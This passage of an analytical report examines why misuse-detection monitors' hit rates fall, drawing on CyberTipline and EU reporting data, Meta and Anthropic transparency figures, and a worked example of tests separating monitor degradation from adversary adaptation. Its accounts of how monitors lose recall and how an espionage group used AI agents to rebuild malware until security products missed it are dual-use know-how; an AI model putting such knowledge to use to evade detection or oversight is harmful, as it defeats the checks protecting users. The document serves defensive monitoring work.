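The law's immediate effects were mixed. Trafficking referrals rose by about 260% from the first half of 2024 to the second, while enticement referrals fell by about 9%. NCMEC suggests that companies may have begun to choose more accurately between categories. If so, some of the rise in trafficking referrals comes from material that companies would previously have reported under another category.

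### Two lapses in European law

Something close to an experiment in switching a monitor off has happened twice in Europe. EU privacy rules generally forbid companies to scan private messages without users' consent. When those rules first applied to online messaging services, in December 2020, they had no exemption for detecting child abuse. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, CyberTipline reports for EU countries fell by about 58% and stayed down until a temporary exemption took effect in 2021. The IWF gives the period of the fall as 18 weeks.

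This is the clearest case of lost coverage in the public record. The fall was large and began on a known date, and the change in the law gave companies a reason to stop scanning, while offenders had no reason to stop at that time. The size of the fall also roughly shows how many European reports then depended on scanning private messages.

The exemption lapsed again on 3 April 2026, with different results. In May, the head of Germany's federal police, Holger Münch, spoke of a noticeable decrease in reports from NCMEC, according to osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*. By late June the police were more cautious, telling the journalist Andre Meister that the numbers had fallen slightly but had always fluctuated, and that they could not yet establish a concrete link with the lapse. They were still receiving more than 500 reports a day, according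 to Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026).

The difference is probably because the companies kept scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would, and Meister notes that they relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. He concludes that Europe doesn't need the exemption. The German figures support the narrower conclusion that reports hold steady for a few months if the largest companies are willing to scan without the exemption. Those companies might have stopped if the lapse had lasted longer or a court had ruled against them.

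The 2020 figure, which campaigners cited as a warning, was a poor forecast for 2026 for the same reason. The law had lapsed in both cases, but the hit count depends on whether the monitor runs. A fuller comparison needs data from the other EU countries, but the country figures that NCMEC released in May 2026 end in December 2025, before the second lapse.

The EU restored the exemption on 31 July 2026, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the exemption still doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Restoring it therefore can't bring back the reports that companies lost to encryption.

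### How many reports turn out to be crimes

Germany also provides a rare outside check on precision. According to a paper from the German parliament, the Bundestag, police judged 89,336 NCMEC reports relevant under German criminal law in 2023 and 106,353 in 2024. Germany told the European Commission that it had received 180,287 and 205,728 reports in those years, so precision by this standard was about 50% and 52%. Meister's figures for 2026 are similar, with slightly more than half relevant.

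By contrast, Google's human reviewers rejected only 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in the EU in 2024, a precision of 99.5%. This is consistent with the German result, because Google's reviewers asked whether an item was abuse material, while the German police asked whether a report from any company pointed to a crime under German law. An operator that switched from Google's standard to the German one would count half as many hits.

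Steady precision can help explain a fall. Precision drops when cases become rarer, but it hardly changes if a company stops scanning part of its traffic, because true and false flags disappear together. The stable German share in 2026 is therefore consistent with a small loss of coverage, but also with ordinary fluctuation.

### The value of a denominator

Under the European exemption, companies had to report on their scanning each year. Five did so for 2023 and 2024, and two of them, Microsoft and LinkedIn, reported how many items they had scanned.

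Microsoft identified more than 32,000 abuse images and other items worldwide in 2023 and more than 26,000 in 2024, a fall of about 19%. Over the same period, the number of items it scanned fell 18%, from 11.7 billion to 9.6 billion. The hit rate stayed at 0.00027%, about 2.7 items per million. The smaller volume is therefore enough to explain the fall in hits, although prevalence and recall could in theory have changed in opposite directions. Microsoft may have scanned less because its users sent less, or because some of their traffic stopped passing through the scanner.

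Within the EU, Microsoft's hits fell much further, from over 9,000 to over 5,800. Microsoft gave no European total for items scanned, so outsiders can't tell whether the European hit rate fell too. LinkedIn gave that total for its own scans. It found two images among 25 million items in 2023 and one among 24 million in 2024, too few to show a trend.

The other companies published counts alone. Meta's fell from 3.6 million items to 1.5 million, the largest fall of all. Google's three counts moved in different directions:

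| Google's detections in the EU | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content items | 1,558 | 1,824 | +17% |
| Accounts reported | 635 | 503 | −21% |
| Reports sent to NCMEC | 734 | 508 | −31% |

Google found more material in fewer accounts. A reader who saw only one row of this table could conclude that misuse had grown or shrunk, depending on the row.

The companies' error rates are also hard to compare. Google divided the number of flags that reviewers rejected by the total number of flags. Meta divided the number of items it restored after appeals by the number it had acted on, which gave 0.32% in 2023 and 0.12% in 2024. That measure leaves out mistakes that nobody successfully appealed. Yubo, a social app for teenagers and young adults, reported 20% and 13% for tools that look for new material and for adults grooming children, which is harder than matching known images. Microsoft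 said it had too little data to calculate a rate.

These rates are all shares of flagged items, so they measure precision, not the false-positive rate. The European Commission conflates the two when it describes a classifier made by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, as having 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". On traffic like Microsoft's, a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce 1,000 false flags per million items and at most about three correct ones, a precision below 0.3%. To reach 99% precision on that traffic, a classifier would have to flag no more than about one innocent item in 37 million.

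National records have similar problems later in the reporting process. Belgium's count fell from 11,910 reports in 2023 to 4,284 in 2024, when it began to count only reports that police could act on. Sweden opened far more police cases in 2023 than in 2022 or 2024 because a national operation worked through neglected reports dating back to 2018, a first-round effect in the police's own files. Poland recorded 9,293 reports in 2024, although NCMEC lists 79,174 concerning Poland.

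Ideally, outcome data would show whether fewer reports meant fewer victims. EU countries identified 23,329 child victims in 2023 and 22,473 in 2024, a drop of 4%, while NCMEC's reports fell by 29%. But Germany accounted for 86% of the 2024 total, and its figure includes abuse unrelated to the internet.

### Meta's removals and its prevalence figures

Meta cut back enforcement in 2025, so removals could fall even if users behaved as before. Its prevalence figures provide a separate check because Meta estimates them by labelling a sample of the content people view.

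Like Pinterest's measure, Meta's prevalence is a share of views, so a post that Meta removes before anyone sees it doesn't count toward it. Prevalence is therefore closer to a measure of what the monitor missed or caught too late than of how much violating content people post, and dividing removals by it doesn't give recall. But if removals fall while view-based prevalence rises, it is reasonable to suspect that recall has fallen.

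Meta reported that prevalence was stable in most areas in late 2025 (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026) and in the first half of 2026 (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). The table lists the exceptions, with the reason Meta gave for each.

| Content | Period | Before | After | Meta's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | Late 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection |
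| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | Late 2025 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | Changed reviewer training and workflows |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed enforcement gaps |
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic, Instagram | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

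These comparisons start after the cutback, so they can't show its effect. They do suggest that in most areas violations did not keep spreading over the following year.

In the second row, Meta admits that the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise by about half because it had changed how its reviewers were trained and how they worked, which altered the labels they gave to the sample. A reader who took the figure at face value would have concluded that the monitor was missing much more nudity than before. Meta's explanation is believable, but the published figures can't confirm that retraining accounts for the whole rise. To show that, Meta would have to publish labels for one sample under both the old and the new training.

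The same doubt applies to the last two rows. In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. The reported prevalence of violent content then rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram. News of wars or attacks could well explain this, since the same videos circulate on both platforms. But a new labeller with a slightly higher false-positive rate would also add about the same amount to both figures, whatever the true prevalence on each. Meta's explanation may be right, and labelling one sample by both methods would again settle the question.

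On Facebook, violent content fell by about a fifth in late 2025 and returned to its earlier level by mid-2026. Meta attributes the fall to its own detection and the rise to outside events. Alternatively, late 2025 may have been a quieter period, or the improvement in detection may not have lasted. Running the old detection settings on the new traffic, as in the split of a hit rate described earlier, would help distinguish between these explanations.

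Meta also publishes precision, which averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Its earlier report instead gave mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content produced. The 0.1% figure sounds far better mainly because its denominator includes the hundreds of billions of posts that Meta left alone. Nearly all of those posts broke no rules, so the figure is close to a false-positive rate. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, so a fault can raise the number of actions as well as lower it.

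Meta reports that it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% figure is the platform's version of programme sensitivity, and under-reporting inflates it in the same way.

### What AI developers publish

OpenAI sent 947 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold rise. The company attributed the rise to expanded capacity to review and act on reports, new products that let users upload images, and growth in the number of users. These reasons are all plausible, and none implies that a larger share of users were misusing the service. Even if the number of users had grown fivefold, reports per user would have risen 16-fold, so review capacity and image uploads would still have to account for much of the rise. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed without figures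 for uploads and review capacity.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives more detail for the first half of 2026. The company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The hub doesn't give the number of active accounts, so a hit rate can't be calculated from these figures. The bans also cover more than misuse, since Anthropic can close an account for breaking its commercial terms or for using the service from an unsupported country. A campaign against users in unsupported countries could raise the total by millions without any change in misuse.

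The appeals give only a rough range for how often Anthropic bans people wrongly. Successful appeals amount to 0.4% of bans, but only 3.5% of bans were appealed, and about one appeal in nine or ten succeeded. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 11% of all bans would be mistakes. The true rate is probably between 0.4% and 11%, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, though many innocent users may open another account instead.

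Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in those six months. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018. Publishing these counts separately helps narrow down why reports fall. If offenders moved from known images to newly generated ones, hash matches would fall and classifier hits should rise, while a fall in both would suggest fewer uploads or a shared fault. The classifier count is harder to interpret because it depends on the classifier's recall, which is unknown.

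AI companies also publish reports on the most serious misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and surveillance. The company chose these cases because they were notable or new, and states that they "aren't typical misuse", so their number can't show a trend in misuse.

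Such reports can document adaptation in individual cases. One espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software and to rebuild the software until it was no longer detected. The group was evading other companies' security products, not Anthropic's monitor, but the case shows how quickly a determined adversary can now respond to detection. Another attacker used an access key stolen from a victim for about three weeks. A monitor that counts accounts would have attributed that misuse to an innocent customer.

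The same report illustrates, on a small scale, why a low hit rate is hard to interpret. Only one of its cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's more capable classes of model, and that was a case of illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers). For cyberattacks, Anthropic points to safeguards that greatly reduce what these models will do. The safeguards may well have blocked or discouraged attackers, but the absence of other cases is also consistent with fewer people having access to these models, or with the attackers who used them being better at hiding.

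A separate Anthropic study examined 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026) reports that 67.3% used AI to write malicious software and 6.5% used it to move through networks they had already broken into. The share that Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, according to Blockchain.News' *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic*.

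That rise may mean attackers became more dangerous, but the share could also have grown without any more dangerous accounts. For example, if there were 33 serious and 67 minor cases in the first half, and 33 serious and 26 minor cases in the second, the serious share would rise from 33% to 56%. Minor offenders might have been deterred, or investigators might have concentrated on serious cases. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't show how the attackers Anthropic missed were changing.

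Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to systems of several AI agents that work autonomously. This change could make attackers harder to detect, but it counts as adaptation only if they made it in response to monitoring. They had an obvious reason unrelated to monitoring, since agents had become much more capable.

### Missing figures and deleted evidence

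The table compares what these sources publish. None of them reports recall.

| Record | What it counts | Amount screened | Prevalence | Errors among flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline | Reports and files | No | No | No |
| Microsoft's EU filing | Items | Worldwide only | No | No |
| Google's EU filing | Items, accounts and reports | No | No | Flags that reviewers rejected |
| Meta's worldwide reports | Content acted on | Rough total of content | Share of views | Precision |
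| Anthropic's hub | Bans, appeals and child-safety reports | No | No | Successful appeals only |

Meta comes closest to publishing what an outside investigator needs. AI services would help most by adding the number of accounts or conversations they screen, separately for each product and detection method. Investigators could then calculate hit rates from the existing counts, and the added numbers would reveal little about how the monitor works. Publishing recall is riskier, because bad actors could learn from a low figure which type of misuse often goes undetected.

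Some of the missing evidence no longer exists. Google reported keeping detected abuse material for at most 12 months, and Meta and LinkedIn reported the same limit for 2024. Meta kept data on users' appeals for 195 days. These limits protect users and, for abuse images, the victims. But a company that notices a slow decline in its hit rate after two years can't run the original material through its current monitor or have reviewers relabel it under new rules.

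A company can keep fingerprints of the images after the images are deleted. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies. A company that stores the fingerprints of its past hits can check whether its current list still contains them. It can't test a classifier this way, because a classifier needs the image and nobody can reconstruct an image from its fingerprint.

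Deletion also makes missed cases harder to study. An investigation may identify an offender years after the monitor missed them, as Sweden's backlog of reports from 2018 suggests. By then the company may have deleted the traffic that would show whether the monitor failed, the offender hid their activity well, or there was nothing to detect at the time.

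## How would an investigation of a fallen hit rate proceed?

Unlike outsiders, a company investigating its own monitor has the traffic and the old software, and it can run experiments. It needs several tests because each gives the same result for at least two possible causes.

The table shows the expected result of each test if one cause acted alone. An asterisk marks a result that another cause in the same row would also produce. A dagger marks a sign of adaptation that selective removal can also produce.

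| Test | Degradation | Adaptation | Depletion | Background decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recount under fixed rules | Fall remains* | Fall remains* | Fall remains* | Fall remains* |
| Replay of old audited cases | Recall falls | Recall holds*† | Recall holds* | Recall holds* |
| Seeded cases of a familiar kind | Recall falls | Recall holds*† | Recall holds* | Recall holds* |
| Hits by screening history | Fall at all screens, then partly recover at later ones | Fall at later screens, and at first screens if newcomers know the trick*† | Hold at first screens, fall at later ones* | Fall at all screens |
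| Random audit: prevalence | Holds or rises* | Holds or rises* | Falls* | Falls* |
| Random audit: recall | Falls* | Falls*† | Holds, unless selective removal lowers it* | Holds* |
| Interval cases | Rise* | Rise* | Fall* | Fall* |
| Warned users compared with users awaiting a warning | No difference* | Warned users change their methods | More warned users stop; the rest keep their methods | No difference* |
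| Holdout: prevalence | Holds* | Holds* | Holds* | Falls |
| Holdout: recall | Falls* | Falls if the trick has spread there, otherwise holds*† | Holds* | Holds* |

Audited prevalence and interval cases seem to distinguish adaptation from selective removal only when one of the two is happening without the other. If bans are working while some users adapt, prevalence can still fall, so a fall doesn't rule out adaptation. The most direct way to tell the two apart is to compare warned users with users awaiting a warning.

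Deterrence by news of the bans is also hard to distinguish from a background decline, because the two look alike both at first screens and in the holdout.

### Which tests come first

An operator can mostly start with the test that takes the least effort, but it should preserve evidence before testing anything. That means pausing the routine deletion of recent traffic, where the law allows, and drawing a random sample of current accounts. Reviewers can label the sample a month later, but without the pause, the operator may have deleted the accounts' traffic by then.

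Checking whether the counting rules have changed takes hours and can end the investigation. Tuberculosis programmes face the same task when the number of reported cases changes. The World Health Organization's handbook *Understanding and using tuberculosis data* (2014) has a checklist that covers changes in access to care, reporting forms, case definitions, staff and outreach. It also reports that, even in the best situations, new cases have fallen by no more than 10% a year nationally, so a steeper fall in reported cases needs another explanation. Online misuse has no such limit, because a spam campaign can end overnight.

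The shape of the fall can also help identify its cause. Tuberculosis reports in WHO's European region were already declining before 2020, when they fell sharply below the trend. WHO interpreted the earlier decline as a real fall in the disease, and the sharp drop as a sign that the pandemic had disrupted detection and reporting.

The operator can then compare its hits with the number expected from each account's screening history. England's breast screening programme makes this comparison for its local services. According to *Age standardised detection ratios* (2024), it divides the number of invasive cancers a service found by the number expected for women of the same ages, with separate expected rates for first and later screens. At ages 55 to 59, the expected rate is 7.03 per 1,000 at a first screen and 4.55 at a later one. The ratio also depends on how these rates are set. The programme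 raised them by 20% in 2021, so the ratio of a service that found as many cancers as before would have dropped by a sixth.

The next step is to replay old cases, which takes a few days if the operator has kept them. The subgroup check described earlier applies here too. Singh and colleagues first test whether any subgroup has had a large drop, then which variables could explain it. These yes-or-no tests need less data than estimating how much each cause contributed, but experts must decide beforehand the smallest group and the smallest drop that would matter. Seeded cases are then used to test the reviewers, who are usually left out of a replay.

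If these tests find a fault that explains the fall, the operator can repair it and see whether hits recover before paying for anything else. Otherwise the operator needs a random audit, which costs more but can still be fast. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's system processes over a million items a day.

Interval cases take little effort to collect but arrive slowly, and a rise in them doesn't prove that the monitor has got worse. In England, about 3 in every 1,000 women screened have a cancer diagnosed before their next screen. Under the NHS guidance *Breast screening* (2024), at least two people independently reread the earlier mammograms before they see the images taken at diagnosis. In about 80% of cases no cancer was visible at the earlier screen, and in another 13% the signs were too subtle for most readers. Most readers would have caught the remaining 7%, or about one cancer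 for every 5,000 women screened. A platform's reviewers could reread the old traffic of missed accounts in the same way, without knowing what was discovered later. If they also see nothing wrong, careless review is an unlikely explanation.

Comparing warned users with users awaiting a warning takes a month or more and delays enforcement. A holdout takes longest, and one started after the hit rate has fallen is too late to explain that fall.

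### A worked example

In this invented case, a platform with a million accounts launches a monitor in January and sweeps every account once every three months. It finds 6.0 cases per 1,000 accounts in January and 2.4 in July. Since launch, the platform has kept a random holdout of 20,000 accounts, in which it blocks harmful requests but bans nobody. Just before the January and July sweeps, it also audits 100,000 of the other accounts.

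The counting rules and the share of new accounts haven't changed, so they explain none of the fall of 3.6. The January audit found 1,000 cases, a prevalence of 1.0%, and the monitor caught 600 of them. When engineers replay these cases in July, the current system catches only 500, so some part of it has got worse. The likely cause is an April update, listed in the change log, that drops attachments from messages.

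The July audit finds 600 cases, a prevalence of 0.6%. The current system catches 240 of them, or 40%. The engineers then restore January's system and run it on the same cases, and it catches 300, or 50%. In the holdout, the platform finds 160 cases, a prevalence of 0.8%.

| Cause | What changed | Lost hits per 1,000 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background decline | Prevalence, from 1.0% to 0.8% | 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
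| Depletion | Prevalence, from 0.8% to 0.6% | 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| Harder cases | January system's recall, from 60% to 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Degradation | Recall on July's cases, from 50% to 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

Each fall in prevalence removes 2 cases per 1,000 accounts, which means 1.2 fewer hits at January's recall of 60%. Each drop in recall applies to July's 6 cases per 1,000 accounts, so a drop of ten percentage points means 0.6 fewer hits. The interval for degradation assumes that the current system misses 80 cases that January's system catches, and catches 20 that January's system misses.

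The platform can be fairly sure that fewer cases account for about 2.4 of the 3.6 lost hits, because the interval for that total is 1.9 to 2.9. It can barely divide those 2.4 between background decline and depletion. The division depends on the difference in prevalence between the holdout and the other accounts, which is 0.2 percentage points with a margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.008 × 0.992 ÷ 20,000 + 0.006 × 0.994 ÷ 100,000) = 0.0013, or 0.13 percentage points

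The bans probably had some effect, but they could account for anything from a sixth to five-sixths of the fall in prevalence. A holdout of 100,000 accounts would have reduced the margin of error to 0.07 percentage points, but would have left about 800 offenders unbanned instead of 160.

The screening-round model provides a rough check. If misuse lasts three months on average, the bans should have cut prevalence by about a quarter by July, from 0.8% to 0.6%, which matches the holdout. But the model predicts a cut of only 3% if misuse lasts one month, and 43% if it lasts six, so the check depends on how accurately the platform can estimate that period.

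The shares also depend on the order of the calculation. In other orders, degradation and harder cases can each account for up to 1.0 lost hits, and fewer cases for as little as 1.6. Averaging over every order, as Zhang and colleagues do, gives 0.8 for degradation, 0.8 for harder cases and 2.0 for fewer cases. Engineers deciding whether to repair the attachment fault should still use 0.6 for degradation, because the repair will act on current traffic. It would raise the hit rate from 2.4 to about 3.0.

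The 0.6 lost to harder cases could come from adaptation or selective removal. Suppose January's bad actors were a mix of the careless users described earlier, whom the monitor catches 90% of the time, and the careful ones, whom it catches 20% of the time. If misuse lasts three months on average, two rounds of bans would lower recall from 60% to about 54% even if no one adapted. Selective removal could plausibly explain about half of the ten-point drop.

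The holdout can help a little, because a recall of only 50% there too would rule out selective removal. But with 160 cases, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, and a result near 60% wouldn't rule out adaptation among users who changed their methods only after a warning.

A better test is to randomise the timing of warnings. At the next sweep, the platform would confirm cases as usual, warn a random half of the users at once and the other half a month later, and ban nobody during that month. It would still block any harmful requests it detected from either group. Reviewers would read both groups' activity, including what the monitor missed. If January's system caught 75% of those still misusing the service in the waiting group but 60% in the warned group, the platform would need about 150 such users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewers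 should also compare each user's methods before and after the warning, because the careless users may be the ones who stop.

### How published procedures compare

Companies already use statistical tests to detect changes in the data their models receive. According to the review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), these tests often reveal little about what caused a change, and staff can start ignoring alerts when they are poorly explained.

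*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published counterpart to the order of tests above. It proposes mapping the causes and effects within a machine learning system, then tracing a shift in three steps. Investigators find the responsible subsystem, look for a fault inside it, and only then ask whether a change in the outside world explains the shift. One possible result is "Cannot Determine", which covers shifts that no known outside factor explains but a hidden fault still might. Any investigation of a monitor should allow for that result too.

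The paper outlines an approach and illustrates it with a customer-retention system, so it offers no evidence of how often the map leads to the right cause. The approach also has no separate step for people trying to avoid detection. A well-disguised user may cause no visible shift in the data, so a misuse investigation needs an audit.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that guessing the cause can be worse than doing nothing. They used a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, and simulated two causes of a fall in recorded activity: less active users, and a failed database join that replaced real activity with zeros. They then estimated the model's F1 score without current labels, using one method that assumes the population has changed and another that assumes the data pipeline has changed.

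| What had really changed | Average error when assuming a population change | Average error when assuming a pipeline fault |
|---|---|---|
| Users were less active | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both had happened, an analyst who assumed that the score hadn't changed at all would have been off by only 0.06.

Leest and colleagues propose recording what went wrong in the pipeline and reproducing it on old labelled data. In the worked example, engineers could strip the attachments from January's audited cases and measure how much recall January's system loses. That would show whether the April update explains the whole loss in the replay, and would need no new labels. *TRACE* (2026) applies a similar comparison before release, running both the old and the retrained model on the original population to check that the retrained one doesn't perform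 worse there.

An investigation at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a decline when there are several faults at once. In early 2026, users complained that its coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the cause was three changes, made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. Each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

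Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. One bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so the company took over a week to find and confirm the cause. It identified another of the changes by removing lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

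As with Claude Code, engineers replaying conversations through a safety monitor may miss a fault if they use a build that differs from the live one or replay only short, fresh conversations. With a dated log of changes, they can undo each change separately and test its effect.

### Records to keep from the day of launch

Several of these tests depend on records that an operator can't recreate later.

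| Record | What the operator can't establish without it | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A first audit, including the raw traffic | Prevalence and recall at the start | A wide range calculated from the hit rate |
| Dates and results of every screen of each account | Whether hits fell only among accounts already screened | Account creation dates |
| A working copy of each system version, with its thresholds, reviewer instructions and dates of use | How the old monitor would do on new cases | The current system's results on old audited cases |
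| Scores of unflagged traffic | Whether scores have begun to bunch below the threshold | New scores from the old system, if both it and the old traffic survive |
| A list of accounts in a random holdout | Whether misuse would have declined anyway | Comparison of regions with different launch dates |

The best time for the first audit is before the monitor has removed anybody. A tuberculosis trial in Malawi followed this order, measuring prevalence between May 2019 and March 2020 and then randomly assigning neighbourhoods to door-to-door screening or standard care (Feasey, Khundi and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of active case-finding for tuberculosis on case-notifications in Blantyre, Malawi*).

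Investigators can also use the audit's own records. For each daily sample, Pinterest stores the items drawn, their weights and labels, and the versions of the policy, prompt and labelling model. When measured prevalence jumps, the company can relabel the same items to check whether the labeller caused the change. Dobi and colleagues say analysts can then look for the cause by querying stored records instead of starting a new study.

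Under ordinary retention rules, companies tend to delete the evidence an investigator needs most. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years when it had detected a violation. After six months, a company with such a rule would still have records of much of the misuse it caught but little of the misuse it missed, and a replay needs both kinds of records.

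Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation needs them. This works for an incident that somebody notices quickly, but less well for a slow decline. A small random sample, labelled at once and kept under strict access rules, would solve much of the problem while affecting far fewer users than keeping everything. Keeping scores is also less intrusive than keeping messages. Neither option covers customers whose agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic rule out storage by default.

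An operator that kept none of this can still measure current prevalence and recall. Suppose the platform in the worked example had only its two hit rates and the July audit. It would know that in July prevalence was 0.6% and recall was 40%. But January's hit rate would fit either a prevalence of 0.6% with perfect recall or a prevalence of 1.5% with 40% recall, so the fall could come entirely from lost recall or entirely from fewer cases.

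If the platform had the January audit but no copy of January's system, it would know that recall had dropped from 60% to 40%. It could still attribute about half of that drop to a fault by replaying January's cases, because the current system catches only 50% of them. Without the holdout, the platform would know that prevalence had fallen by 0.4 percentage points, but not how much of that fall the bans had caused.

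The platform can still use seeded cases to measure how well the monitor catches familiar misuse today, and it can randomly delay warnings to see whether users are adapting. It can also use the July audit as the baseline for the next comparison, provided it keeps the accounts it sampled and a working copy of the system that screened them.
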